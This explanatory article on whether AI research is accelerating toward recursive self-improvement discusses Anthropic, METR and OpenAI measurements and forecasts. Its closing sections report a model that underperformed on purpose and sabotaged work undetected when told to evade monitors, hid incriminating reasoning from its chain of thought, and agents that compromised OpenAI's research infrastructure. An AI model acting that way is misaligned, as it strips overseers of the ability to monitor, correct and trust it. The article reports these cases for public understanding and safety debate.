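However, Amdahl's law is a weaker objection than it may sound. A tenfold speedup would be enormous, and the limit rises to a hundredfold if AI does 99% of the work. The law also doesn't show whether progress would keep accelerating.

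That depends on how long each doubling of ability takes compared with the one before. Call this ratio *f*, and suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| *f* | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 weeks | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 7.5 years | 33 years |

Progress accelerates if *f* is below 1 and slows if it is above 1. With *f* fixed at 0.8, an endless series of doublings would take five years. That is physically impossible, so *f* would have to rise eventually, perhaps when the system ran short of chips, but many doublings could happen first.

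Estimates of *f* start from how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its ability doubles the research it does per year. If each doubling of all the research done so far yields *m* doublings of ability, then in the long run

$$f = 2^{1/m - 1}$$

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought took 1.2 as their central value of *m* for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central value gives an *f* of about 0.89, so progress would accelerate gently. Across the range, *f* falls from 2.8 at the low end, where progress would slow sharply, to 0.61 at the high end, where it would explode. Past data on AI research therefore don't settle which case holds.

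Computing power is another uncertainty, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Also in 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. One version of their model suggested that they can, but another, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, suggested that they can't.

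### A laboratory and an agent are different routes

These estimates, like most forecasts of recursive self-improvement, are about whole laboratories. A laboratory automates its research by giving its staff AI tools, running more experiments and training a new model, which then helps build the next one. By contrast, the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors are single programs that rewrite their own harness but leave the underlying model unchanged.

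We can learn little about one route from evidence about the other. A laboratory might double its research pace because its engineers write code faster, even if no agent had ever improved its own improver. AIDE² could pass a flawless swap test without speeding up its developer's research, if the developer lacked the chips to try more ideas.

A laboratory's equivalent of a swap test would give an older model to one research team and a newer model to a matched team with the same computing power, then compare the models the teams produced. That would mean training two advanced models just for the comparison. The evidence from laboratories instead comes from changes over time, when staff, chips and methods also changed.

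The routes may converge. The Decoder, a news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out post-training, the later stages of a model's training, on the smaller Luna with little instruction. An agent that can do this reliably can make the changes in the weights row of the table of possible changes, at least to models smaller than itself.

### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's essay argues that AI may be able to design its own successor sooner than most institutions expect. Much of its evidence is about code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

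These measurements count lines of code, and Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, helps explain why. Suppose coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and research needs coding and other work in a fixed ratio. Even if coding became instantaneous, the engineer could do at most twice as much of each. If code output rose eightfold, each unit of other work would come with at least four times as much code as before, and the extra code would probably be less valuable.

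Anthropic also asked 130 research staff in March how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic expects is somewhat too high. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. In its own survey of how people use AI at work, METR (2026) found that respondents reported a median speedup of three times, but a median gain in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

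Some of Anthropic's experiments don't rely on self-reports. In one, it asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, but the comparison between models is fair.

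In another experiment, agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable. The agents closed 97% of the gap, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

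### Can Claude choose what to work on?

Anthropic identifies the choice of goals as the main remaining gap. Its most direct evidence that the gap is narrowing comes from 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a wrong turn. Models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's actual next step. It judged the model's suggestion better in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

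This test favoured the models because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researchers made mistakes. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The first result shows that newer models did better than older ones, but it is far from evidence that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

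Anthropic's main reply is that good judgement may matter less than people assume. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a model larger, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is already good at this. Even if people still set the direction, each can direct far more work than before. This is a reasonable argument for faster progress, but not for full recursive self-improvement, in which nobody needs to set the direction.

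The essay describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls, either because good judgement doesn't come from more training or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the development while people choose directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic thinks that the first is unlikely and that the evidence points towards the second. It considers the third plausible but gives no date or probability for it.

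Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the essay's two authors, personally estimates a 60% or higher chance that AI development can run without human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark sees a lot of unpublished evidence, but his estimate is a forecast rather than a measurement, and his company has a financial interest in the technology.

### METR's assessment

For 11 weeks from mid-August 2026, staff from METR, an outside group, also examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

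Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic's models improved as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before, so progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

The size of the speedup is less certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) puts it at 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the benchmark tasks also have clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

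METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic now progresses at twice its old pace, it would progress at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. The 80% estimate is the most important number for recursive self-improvement and also the hardest to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

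In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest steady progress apart from a single jump when Mythos appeared. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. Even so, one fast year doesn't show that *f* is below 1, because a laboratory that moved once from one steady pace to another twice as fast would produce a similar result.

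METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too. METR also understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR there were signs this could change soon.

### What a doubled pace would require

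If overall progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute half. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and about AI's share of it.

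Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, in a formula that economists call a Cobb–Douglas function:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

With the same number of chips, tripling software progress then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range of two to three therefore corresponds to four to nine times as much labour.

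Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve times, although such reports have the weaknesses described above.

Under the same formula, a hundredfold increase in labour would make software progress only ten times faster if computing power for experiments stayed the same. If experiments need labour and chips in a fixed ratio, the extra labour might achieve nothing. But better AI could find ways to learn more from each experiment, and TasteVal's results suggest that this is already happening on short, well-defined problems.

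Cotra thinks AI is likely to speed up researchers more and more as it improves. If that acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The rate of compounding and the supply of chips could both make this extrapolation wrong.

### OpenAI's intern and its planned researcher

In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. This is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

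By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. This ratio measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI notes that they had many more chips to run them on.

In the same data, more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. People still set research priorities, decide which results to pursue and choose whether to scale up or deploy a system. The step from intern to researcher therefore requires high-level planning, the skill for which OpenAI has published the least evidence.

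OpenAI also has an index of self-improvement, which combines tests of real research work such as debugging, speeding up code, running experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher on it than GPT-5.5. The index measures how well a model does tasks that people have chosen. Doing these tasks better could make faster progress possible, but a higher score doesn't show that any model has helped to build a better successor, or that later gains will be larger. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement when it was released in July.

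Some outside forecasts are even faster. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may almost fully automate it by the end of that year. Dismissing such forecasts as hype is risky. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

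### The case against the forecasts

Salvaggio's point about training on checkable answers also applies to METR's assessment. The assessment doesn't rule out that benchmark scores rose only because developers got better at training for this kind of problem, and METR gave a similar caveat.

Salvaggio's question about the "self" applies to laboratories too. In any loop, something has to produce the signal that separates better from worse, and something has to decide when to change it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people still do much of this work. A company in which people use AI has improved, and it would be misleading to describe that as a model improving itself. Anthropic would partly agree, since it says that full recursive self-improvement hasn't happened yet. The disagreement is about whether models will soon take over the remaining decisions.

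Salvaggio offers two reasons to doubt it. The first is that many copies of a model share the same training, so they tend to choose similar tasks and ideas. Without new input, a closed loop could amplify its own noise, like a microphone too close to its speaker. Systems that write their own exercises show a similar narrowing, although a laboratory can counter it with new data, human suggestions and experimental results.

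The other reason comes from a study in the summer of 2026, in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results. The agents could build and run experiments, but they did badly at deciding what evidence would answer the question, and they kept using approaches that had clearly failed. The study is a better test of open-ended research than a benchmark with a ready-made score, though the models it tested are now several months old. Salvaggio anticipates the reply that nobody claims current models can do this.

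Both sides could be right about different things. AI research is unusually well suited to automation because much of its output is code and a laboratory can score a new model on thousands of checkable tasks. If the 2028 forecasts come true, a laboratory might automate nearly all of its research and still be unable to tell reliably whether its newest model writes better summaries for a hospital director. The full goal covers any task, so the laboratory would not meet it unless its automated researchers also solved that problem.

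### Why developers keep people in the loop

Developers also have safety reasons to keep people in the loop, even where they could remove them. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that such self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", because it could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI.

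One worry is that faults could accumulate. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions, and a model with such a fault might pass it on to a successor it trained. Anthropic warns that these faults could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation. A bad edit to a harness can spread in the same way, but a person can find and remove it, whereas nobody can reliably do that for a fault in a model's weights.

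Better models may also be harder to monitor. Developers monitor an agent partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. Astra otherwise broke safety rules less often than its predecessor, so OpenAI doesn't present this as evidence that the model is hostile. But a loop without people would depend entirely on such monitors.

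Human review is therefore both a bottleneck and a safeguard. By Amdahl's law, the more work AI does, the more a laboratory can gain by cutting the time people spend checking it. Competition adds to the incentive to cut review. Automating research could also help safety, since an automated researcher could work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building one.

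An early warning would help developers decide when to slow down. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven research, which the company crosses when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed it, though METR agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

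OpenAI has already had to interrupt its research. In July 2026, it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. In August, it restricted Astra further because the model could carry out cyberattacks. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by using other models more.

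Restricting one model may therefore slow a laboratory very little, and a pause at one laboratory may let others overtake it. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It proposes to help build ways to verify this, which would have to work across several countries. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.
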